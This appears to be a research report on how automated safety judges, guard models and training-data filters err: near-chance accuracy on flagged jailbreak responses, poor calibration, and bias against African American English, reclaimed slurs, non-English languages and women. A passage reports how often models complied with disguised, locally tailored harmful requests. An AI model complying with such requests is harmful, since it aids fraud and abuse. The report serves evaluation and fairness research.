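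### Text from a different source

A judge can also fail when it labels text from a source that its developers didn't test. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four automated judges with human labels on responses that four language models gave when testers tried to make them misbehave. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. (The paper gives the average as both 57% and 53%.) Earlier validation studies had reported much higher agreement with people.

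How the researchers chose the responses explains much of this difference. They first ran another automated judge over all the responses and had people label only the 6,642 it flagged. People found 1,437 of these (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these percentages, but the counts fit its statement that the most harmless ratings were the most common. The researchers then selected 2,746 responses so that half were harmful and half harmless.

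This procedure removes most of the easy cases. The first judge passed nearly all the plain refusals, so they are gone, and the harmless responses that remain are ones it wrongly flagged. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are obvious refusals that it gets right. If it is right about only 55% of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. The near-chance result therefore describes how judges handle responses that another judge has flagged, and is weak evidence of their accuracy in ordinary use.

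There was good reason to choose the responses this way. Most attempts to make a model misbehave fail, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on refusals. And in safety testing, the flagged responses are the ones that count. Testers often collect many responses to one request and consider the model unsafe if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false positive among 100 of them is

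1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A method that produces more responses can therefore look more successful at breaking a model's safeguards without producing more harm. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

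Within the study, accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the text. When testers simply asked for harmful content, the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on one model's answers and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the testers' method.

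Some of the disagreement may also come from the definition of harm. The human raters counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work or it gave only part of what was asked. A judge that counts only usable instructions as harmful would not match many of those labels.

### Confidence scores

All this would matter less if judges were unsure when they were wrong, because the operator could then send the uncertain cases to a person. A guard model's confidence comes from the numbers it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" before it answers. If these numbers are s and u, its probability for "unsafe" is

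eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether such probabilities can be trusted. A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

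Suppose a judge gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 97% but gets only 82% of them right. It gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% of those right. Its calibration error is

0.8 × |0.82 − 0.97| + 0.2 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.13

or 13%. An operator who sent every verdict below 90% confidence to a person would catch 70 of this judge's mistakes and miss 144.

Liu and colleagues examined nine guard models on 12 datasets. Several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, including many wrong ones. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for models' responses. Calibration error also depended heavily on the source of the text. For the first Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from one language model and 49.4% on those from another.

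One fix is to divide s and u by the same number, which Liu and colleagues found helpful for judging responses. If u is 4 higher than s, the model gives a 98% probability that the text is unsafe. Dividing both by 2 lowers this to 88% without changing the verdict. Choosing the right number requires labelled examples, though, and a number that suits one source of text may not suit another. Pinneri and Louizos found that training for consistent verdicts across paraphrases reduced calibration error by up to 40%.

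Newer guard models have improved somewhat. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for one called LLaDA-Guard. It also reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate models tested but had less reliable confidence scores, so even the most accurate judge may not give useful warnings that a verdict could be wrong.

Another approach is to use a second model to predict whether the judge's verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such models on 13 datasets that were not in their training data. All of them did better than assuming that every verdict was right, but even the best had a calibration error of about 21%, so their confidence, like the judge's, was unreliable on unfamiliar text.

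## How do dialect, language and culture change the verdict?

Suppose a chatbot recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift, and an LLM judge has to decide whether the answer is acceptable. The flowers signify death in France, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench*, so the advice is bad for a user in Lyon but fine for one in Chicago, whatever language the chatbot answers in.

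The judge could get this wrong for several reasons. It may process French less accurately than English. It may process the French accurately but fail to connect the flowers with death. Or its training labels may come from Americans, who would probably approve of the flowers in either city. The language or dialect of a text, the cultural setting it describes and the culture of the raters can each change a verdict separately, though people often treat them as one problem of "cultural bias".

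### African American English

African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans use, though not in every situation. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in this dialect means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

One cause is how researchers collect training examples. Sap and colleagues examined two labelled collections of tweets, one of which began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Crowd workers labelled 77% of the resulting 24,783 tweets offensive and another 6% hateful. A classifier trained on such a collection gets few harmless tweets, so it has little chance to learn that a word like "ass" is often harmless.

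Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a program built from tweets' locations and US census data. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely raters were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels. Among tweets that the raters had not called offensive, the classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in the English typical of white users.

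Overall accuracy did not show this at all. The classifier was 94% accurate on African American English and 88% accurate on white users' English, so it seemed to work better for Black users. This can happen when nearly all the tweets in a dialect are labeled offensive. For example, if 900 of 1,000 tweets are labeled offensive and the classifier gets 891 of those right, it can wrongly flag 46 of the other 100 and still classify 945 of the 1,000 correctly.

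The raters were another cause. Sap and colleagues had separate groups of crowd workers judge the same tweets. Workers who were given no information about dialect said in 42.5% of their answers that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers whose form named the dialect and asked them to consider what it suggested about the author's race. Some workers in the first group had probably misread the dialect. But three quarters of the workers were white, and some in the second group may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

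Other datasets have the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one. That study, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), also mentions that language identification programs are more likely to misclassify African American English as non-English.

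In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) repeated the comparison with toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. It gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 in Standard American English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. Its average score for hatred of a group was almost nine times as high for the African American English tweets.

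However, the median tweet in African American English scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for much of the gap. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and inferred their dialect with a program, as Sap and colleagues had done. Some of the gap could therefore come from the tweets' content. Toxic-bert's developers now recommend a newer version, which Ghimire did not test.

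Raising the threshold doesn't remove the disparity. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged a larger share of tweets in African American English at every threshold between the two extremes. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a judge less sensitive also gives speakers of the dialect less protection from real abuse.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs, such as the one in the film critic's line, create a similar problem. HateCheck, a 2021 set of tests, pairs hateful and harmless sentences that share such a word. For example, it pairs the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" with the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights."

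Sabadin and colleagues report that when HateCheck's developers tested four models, the models were right about only 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. A likely reason is that training data contains many sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" and few in which people use a slur for themselves. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and in another study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, a toxicity classifier scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

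Newer models still make this mistake. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model, it flagged 52% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs.

HateCheck's sentences are also easier to judge than the film review, since "we fought hard" suggests that the speaker belongs to the group. The critic's line contains no such clue, and operators can't always tell the judge who wrote a text. Asking users about their sexuality would be intrusive, and a hostile user could lie.

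### Detecting hate in other languages

Most labelled datasets contain a much higher share of hateful posts than real websites do. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled tweets from everything posted on Twitter in 24 hours in September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained raters labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

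The team tested Perspective, other public classifiers and two small language models. Average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the real day of tweets.

Some of this drop reflects the low base rate. Ranking tweets at random would give an average precision equal to the base rate, about 0.7% here, so 9.4% is much better than guessing. But a site has to work with its real base rate, and at 9.4% precision about ten of every eleven flagged tweets are not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of the hate would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets. For English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day.

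Counting only the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English had the most labelled data and scored only 10.1%, about the same as Arabic at 10.2%. Tonneau and colleagues found that the amount of labelled data did not significantly predict performance. A better predictor was whether researchers had studied the groups that people attack in that language. Political hate, for instance, was common in English tweets but rare in English datasets.

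Base rates may explain some of the differences between countries too. Average precision was 42.9% for India and 12.3% for the United States, but hateful tweets were also more common in India, at 1.7% of tweets compared with 0.5%. In both countries, the best model did about 25 times better than a random ranking, so by this rough measure detection was about equally good.

The evidence for local tools is stronger in Nigeria. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% there, while Perspective scored 8.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the Nigerian classifier, because HateDay's labelling rules were partly based on the ones used to build it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

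Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent guard models on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They chose hateful sentences without slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as those quoting it to condemn it. The table gives some results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The ranking score is the ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For native speakers, the table gives the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

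| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model performed close to chance in Hindi, but it flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. If a company published only its false positives, Hindi speakers would appear to be treated best.

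A bigger model didn't fix this. From the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to the larger one, the ranking score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and didn't change in Hindi, while the average for the nine other languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Small tests can make languages look unequal by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a judge had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 texts per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst. The gap between English and Hindi in the share of hate missed is 68.5 points, which is too large to be chance. But developers built these guard models to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software.

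The French results depended heavily on the raters. French speakers labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, disagreeing with the experts who had written or checked them. As a result, the speakers scored only 0.70, below the model's 0.80. They may have had a broader idea of what counts as hateful than the experts did, so their lower score doesn't show that the model understood French better.

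### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

Meta's moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Gaza shows how these causes can combine. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine whether it had treated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. BSR published its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, in September 2022.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The classifier's false positives added to the wrongful removals in Arabic, and the lack of a Hebrew classifier left Hebrew speakers with less protection from hate and incitement in their language.

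Dialect probably contributed. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were likely to be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because it is less common than other dialects. The classifiers had also learned from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom didn't understand the dialect or the context.

Other errors came from Meta's rules and blocklists more than from language. Meta banned praise of organisations on a list shaped by US terrorism law, and made no exception for praising what a group did as a government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break this rule by talking about local politics. A judge that applied the rule perfectly would still have removed those posts. An employee of a Meta contractor also put #AlAqsa on a blocklist, which hid the hashtag from search results. The employee was working from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, but people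 were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional, but in a joint statement on Human Rights Watch's website (2022), rights groups described "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others, according to Lawfare. However, according to a footnote obtained by The Intercept (2022), Meta's response was not an admission of any of the findings. BSR also cautions that nobody knew how much content in each language had broken the rules, so its data can't show what the right removal rates would have been.

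Leaked documents suggest that Facebook made many errors when screening Arabic posts for terrorist content. York and McSherry recall a leaked statistic about mistakes by Facebook's detection algorithms. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) gives the figure as 77% but attributes the mistakes to human moderators, who it says "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". Taken literally, this means that moderators flagged 77% of the harmless posts they saw, a false positive rate of 77%. More plausibly, 77% of the posts they flagged were harmless, a precision of 23%.

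It may not matter much whether people or algorithms made the mistakes, because if Meta trained its classifiers on moderators' decisions, as BSR describes, the classifiers would tend to repeat them. In a later study, researchers led by a team at the University of Edinburgh re-examined 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict and concluded that more than half should have stayed up, as the university reports in *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. Facebook's AI was also failing to detect violent hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic, according to ISD, a research group that helped Politico review the leaked documents.

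### Local customs and universal rules

A judge that handles a language perfectly still has to work out whose norms apply. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on this in *ScopeBench*. They collected 2,348 local norms from 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which recalls a funeral rite. They also collected 975 norms they considered universal, such as the ban on torture.

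When the models had to label each norm as universal or local, they rarely called a local norm universal (7.6% of the time at worst), but some often made the opposite mistake. GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms local, while Llama 4 Scout did so for 0.2%.

The pattern reversed when the researchers asked whether a norm was specifically tied to a single country's culture. The models almost never tied a universal norm to a country, but they tied up to a third of the local norms to a country other than the one that had supplied them. Liang and colleagues count these answers as errors, although some may be correct, since neighbouring countries share many customs.

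In the last test, GPT-5.5 wrote misleading statements about the norms, each model assessed their accuracy, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers. Excluding one model that kept refusing the task, the models failed 29% to 51% of the time, either accepting the error or giving other wrong guidance. They failed only 2% to 17% of the time when a statement presented a local custom as binding on everyone, but 44% to 87% of the time when it presented a universal protection as a local custom. Models that had labelled the norms more accurately did no better here (correlation 0.09).

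These figures may overstate the danger. A model could reasonably agree that Swedish culture forbids torture because the statement is true, even though it is misleading if it implies that other cultures allow torture.

The "universal" labels may also partly reflect American views. About two thirds of these norms come from safety and ethics datasets, including Social Chemistry and ETHICS, which also supplied Delphi's mostly American judgements. At least two of three raters with broad cross-cultural backgrounds had to confirm each label, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

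### Noticing a taboo

Choi and colleagues tested whether models detect a cultural taboo when the user hasn't asked about it. In one scenario, a user in Türkiye makes a larger request and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which people there consider disrespectful. Ten widely used models detected such taboos 83% of the time in short, direct questions, but only 50% of the time in the longer scenarios.

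The same study measured how well models resist misuse in ten countries. The researchers wrote disguised harmful requests that drew on local circumstances, such as one about how to commit fraud using the large deposits that South Korean tenants pay. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Taboos noticed in longer scenarios |
|---|---|---|
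| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Across all ten models, those that were harder to misuse tended to detect more taboos (a correlation of −0.74 between the two columns). Most of this pattern came from three models with downloadable weights, and among the other seven the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini detected the most taboos but complied with 43% of the harmful requests, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

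The researchers also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Most detected fewer than 15% of the taboos. Several appeared hard to misuse mainly because their answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

For countries with non-European languages, models detected more taboos when the scenario was in English than in the local language, which helps separate the effect of language from that of cultural setting. The models must have learned about these taboos in training, but were less able to apply that knowledge in the local language. *AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowing about a culture and applying that knowledge. Across 22 countries, models' accuracy on questions about a custom had almost no correlation with how respectfully they answered provocative questions about it. A method that made models draw on what they had learned about the culture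 raised their respect scores by 12 percentage points.

These studies tested models as assistants, but an LLM judge is often the same model with a different prompt. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did test LLM judges and found low consistency in the judges' verdicts on cultural sensitivity.

An operator can help the judge by including the user's country in the prompt. A judge that receives only the text of the chrysanthemum answer has to give the same verdict for Lyon and Chicago, so it produces either a false negative in Lyon or a false positive in Chicago. If it also receives the country, it can get both right, but only if it connects the flowers with death. The ten models detected just 46% of French taboos in the longer scenarios. They did much better when the question was direct, so telling the judge to check for local customs would probably help.

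### When should a judge adapt?

A judge can adapt its verdict on flowers to local norms without harming anyone. Deciding what it should do is much harder when a local norm permits something that hurts people or forbids something that others regard as a right.

The case for universal standards is that some harms, such as torture, don't depend on local opinion. A local norm may also reflect only the view of the majority or of whoever holds power. An automated judge that adapted to the prejudice against Roma that Talat and colleagues describe would stop protecting Roma where they need it most. Adapting also requires the judge to guess a user's culture, and some users would cite custom to excuse abuse. A single standard is easier to predict and to challenge.

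The case for local standards is that universal ones reflect the culture of whoever writes them. Delphi's answers reflected the views of its American raters, and Meta applied a list shaped by US law to Palestinians discussing their own government. Applying the same rule everywhere can also produce unequal results, as it did for speakers of African American English. Liang and colleagues favor universal standards for basic protections, but acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions disagree and that the boundary is unclear.

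Many apparent conflicts over values are about meaning. "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless because of what it means in the dialect, and a judge that recognises this is still applying the same rule against insults. Fraud involving Korean housing deposits is still fraud, but a judge needs local knowledge to detect it. Adapting to dialect and local context in this way makes a universal standard work better without excusing any harm.

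Adapting an automated judge to a community's norms excuses harm when it removes protection from someone who hasn't agreed to give it up. If a community tolerates threats against women who leave their husbands, the threats are no less frightening, and the judge should flag them as it would anywhere else.

The hardest cases are norms that restrict speech or private life. Choi and colleagues include laws against insulting a monarch among the sensitivities that a model should notice. A chatbot helps a tourist by warning her about such a law, but an automated judge that removes a citizen's post because of it helps enforce the law against her, which people who value free expression would call a harm in itself. Operators can therefore use local norms much more freely when giving advice than when removing posts. If the law requires a removal, the operator can limit it to that country and tell the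 user that the law is the reason.

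## What does an unchecked filter remove from training data?

A training-data filter is nearly always the only check on which pages are kept. Authors don't find out when it drops their pages, and developers seldom look at what was dropped. Most of the evidence about filters' mistakes comes from researchers who reran published filters and examined the rejected text.

### From web crawl to corpus

Most large collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe in unusual detail how developers turn such an archive into a corpus. Dolma is a collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners built for research on language models. Its web pages went through these main steps:

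1. A program guessed the language of each page and dropped those unlikely to be in English, which removed 61.7% of the data.
2. Another program deleted paragraphs that appear on many pages, such as menus. Together, the first two steps reduced 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.
3. The team removed repeated copies. Dropping pages with the same web address removed 53.2% of the documents, and dropping identical texts removed 14.9% of the rest.
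4. Quality rules looked for signs of poor prose. One rule, which deletes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, marked 22.7% of all characters for removal.
5. Two classifiers scored every sentence, one for hate and the other for obscenity. Deleting the high-scoring sentences removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text.

The harm filter therefore accounts for a small part of the text removed. But it is the only one of these steps that selects text by what it says about people, so its mistakes are more likely to affect particular groups.

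Soldaini and colleagues call it infeasible to inspect Dolma by hand, and the discarded text is just as hard to read in full. One filter used for C4, an older collection, rejected about 30 million documents. Reading them at one per minute would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. But one person could read a few hundred rejected documents in a day, which is enough to discover that a filter is mostly wrong.

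### The C4 blocklist

Google researchers made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, dropping any document that contained a word on a blocklist of "bad words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, audited C4 by recreating it without the blocklist and comparing the two versions. The list, originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, included "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

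C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, and the version without the blocklist has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The blocklist removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the ones that stayed averaged about 430.

Long documents are at a disadvantage because a single listed word is enough to remove them. Suppose that one word in 20,000 is on the list and that such words occur at random. The chance that a document of n words contains at least one is

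1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ

This is about 2% for a page of 400 words and 18% for a page of 4,000, even if both use equally clean language.

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the rejected documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some medical pages may be harmful, but mentioning sex seems a poor reason to remove them and leave a language model with less to learn from about health.

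Words for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than other words for people's identities. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 rejected documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled documents were the kind of text that C4's makers wanted to exclude, but the blocklist also removed a considerable amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

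In the audit's best-known finding, the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. Dodge and colleagues inferred the dialects with the same kind of program that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets. Such a program may mistake pages with slang or swearing for African American English. Those pages are also more likely to contain a word on the blocklist, so these errors could inflate the 42%.

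African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, or roughly 255,000. If the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in this dialect, there were about 440,000 before, which would have been 0.11% of the unfiltered version. The blocklist made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage had other causes. The crawl may have contained few such pages, or earlier steps may have removed them. For example, C4's language filter kept only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be English, and such programs are more likely to misclassify this dialect.

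Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build collections of web text.

### Choosing a cutoff

Dolma's developers didn't apply this blocklist to the web pages they processed themselves, but they added C4 as a source, so some of Dolma's text had already been filtered with the blocklist.

Their two harm classifiers were trained on a public set of comments labelled for Jigsaw. Because the classifiers score sentences, filtering would remove only the offending line from a film review, much less text than C4's method would remove.

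The team compared a threshold of 0.4, which removed the 5.5% to 7.3% mentioned above, with one of 0.0004, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left too little text to reach the planned size. The team did not base either threshold on an estimate of how many of the deleted sentences were harmful.

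Soldaini and colleagues checked their classifier for bias against varieties of English, which few developers have done. They collected comments from Reddit forums about particular countries and assumed that these forums contain about the same share of toxic comments. At every threshold, the share of comments the classifier flagged differed by less than five percentage points between any two countries, so they concluded that it had little or no bias.

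This evidence is useful but has two weaknesses. A gap of under five points can still be large in relative terms. If the classifier flagged 3% of comments in one country's forum and 7% in another's, the second country's writers would lose more than twice the share of their comments. The check also compared countries, so it can't show how the classifier treats African American English, the dialect for which there was already evidence of bias.

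For Apertus, an open multilingual model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, the developers set the cutoff differently. They drop the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language they filter. This helps because a classifier may give higher scores in one language than in another, and a fixed threshold could then delete far more of that language. But the filter removes 5% whatever the true rate of harm. Out of a million documents, it drops 50,000. If 1% are harmful, at least 40,000 of the dropped documents are acceptable, even if the classifier ranks them perfectly. If 10% are harmful, at least half of the harmful documents stay in.

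### Whose names disappear?

These filters differ in both how much they remove and what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same text to see which people each one affects. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl and searched them for mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were "Western" or "post-colonial", a term that covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

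| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
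| Quality filter: similar to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

*Share of mentions removed by each filter.*

Each of the five harm filters removed its largest share from a group of women, and for four of the filters that group was Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women in training data.

C4's blocklist clearly lowers women's share of all mentions, but the effect is small. By these figures, the share would fall from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filters have the opposite effect and remove much more text. The stricter one would raise women's share to 24.7%. A developer who used both kinds of filter could end up with data in which women have a higher share of mentions than they do on the web.

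The kind of text a filter removes probably matters more than the amount. The most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, so the blocklist was partly doing what its users wanted. The Hatebase list is harder to defend. Its five most frequently matched entries included "married to" and "dykes", so it would delete a sentence about somebody's wedding and the critic's line about a film where the dykes win.

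The study counts only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, most of whom are Western men. It can't show how filters treat text about private people, or text that discusses a group without naming anyone.

Choosing a filter also means choosing a definition of harm. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. Nor can a quality filter do a harm filter's job. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a harm filter had flagged, so it was slightly kinder to the suspect sentences than to the rest. (The text of the paper gives 93.5% for the second figure, but its table gives 90.5%.)

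### What developers disclose

Researchers could run these seven filters because they had been published or described well enough to copy. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that such openness has become less common. The makers of early models such as BERT simply picked sources they trusted. Around 2020 and 2021, some developers began to publish their filters and even the unfiltered text. More recent reports are often vague. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but doesn't identify them.

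The survey lists ten models whose reports don't mention a strategy, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. It also lists GPT-4, which seems too harsh because, according to Soldaini and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that it had used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its policies, such as erotic content. But nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that filtering or measure its errors from this description.

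A recent example is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that the American company Reflection AI released with downloadable weights in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) devotes one sentence of its introduction to the filtering of harmful content and personal information before training. It describes quality filtering far more thoroughly, giving the share of text lost at each stage. Together, these stages reduced the English web pages from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Before adopting a rule, the team inspected documents that the rule would remove and documents that it would keep. The team also tested its quality classifier on well-written documents about taboo subjects to make sure that it didn't reject them for their topic. For a filter that removes blank pages from scanned documents, the team reports a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%.

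That account gives no comparable figures for harmful content. Reflection AI may well have checked its harm filter just as carefully without publishing the results. Its work on quality shows that inspecting samples of rejected text is practical even for a collection of this size.

### Would people have kept the text?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked people to judge what the filters remove. They audited four training-data filters (C4's blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit communities) and three guard models (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard). They ran all seven on single sentences from Common Crawl.

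Two students then read 500 of the sentences and decided, for each one, whether to remove the document. They could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged.

One sentence they would have kept describes a film whose best characters are "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". Another explains how doctors examine a wart. Dolma's classifier flagged it, perhaps because it mentions scraping skin and blood clots. The most common reason for keeping a sentence was practical information (76 sentences), followed by political viewpoints (54).

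Some of the other choices are more debatable. The students wanted to keep an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", because removing it might make sex workers less visible, but they wanted to remove a similar advertisement for women who perform on webcams. Many developers would exclude both. A vote to keep a sentence therefore doesn't always mean the sentence was harmless. The form's question about the harm of removal also encouraged such votes.

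The two students were linguistics undergraduates interning with the research team. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. If both voted for removal equally often, each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences. They would then have agreed on removing about 46 of the 500 and disagreed on 75. Requiring both votes for removal would keep 91% of the sample, while letting either student remove a sentence would keep 76%.

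The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers deliberately included more of the sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. This suits a study of disagreement, but it leaves too little of the text that every system flags, which is more likely to be harmful. The true share of flagged text that people would keep is therefore probably lower than 88.5%. The researchers also used the guard models outside their usual role of checking conversations with chatbots, and they counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

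The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
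| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The researchers calculated these figures only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that C4's blocklist removes three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. Restricting the sample in this way can create a gap between groups even when a filter treats them identically.

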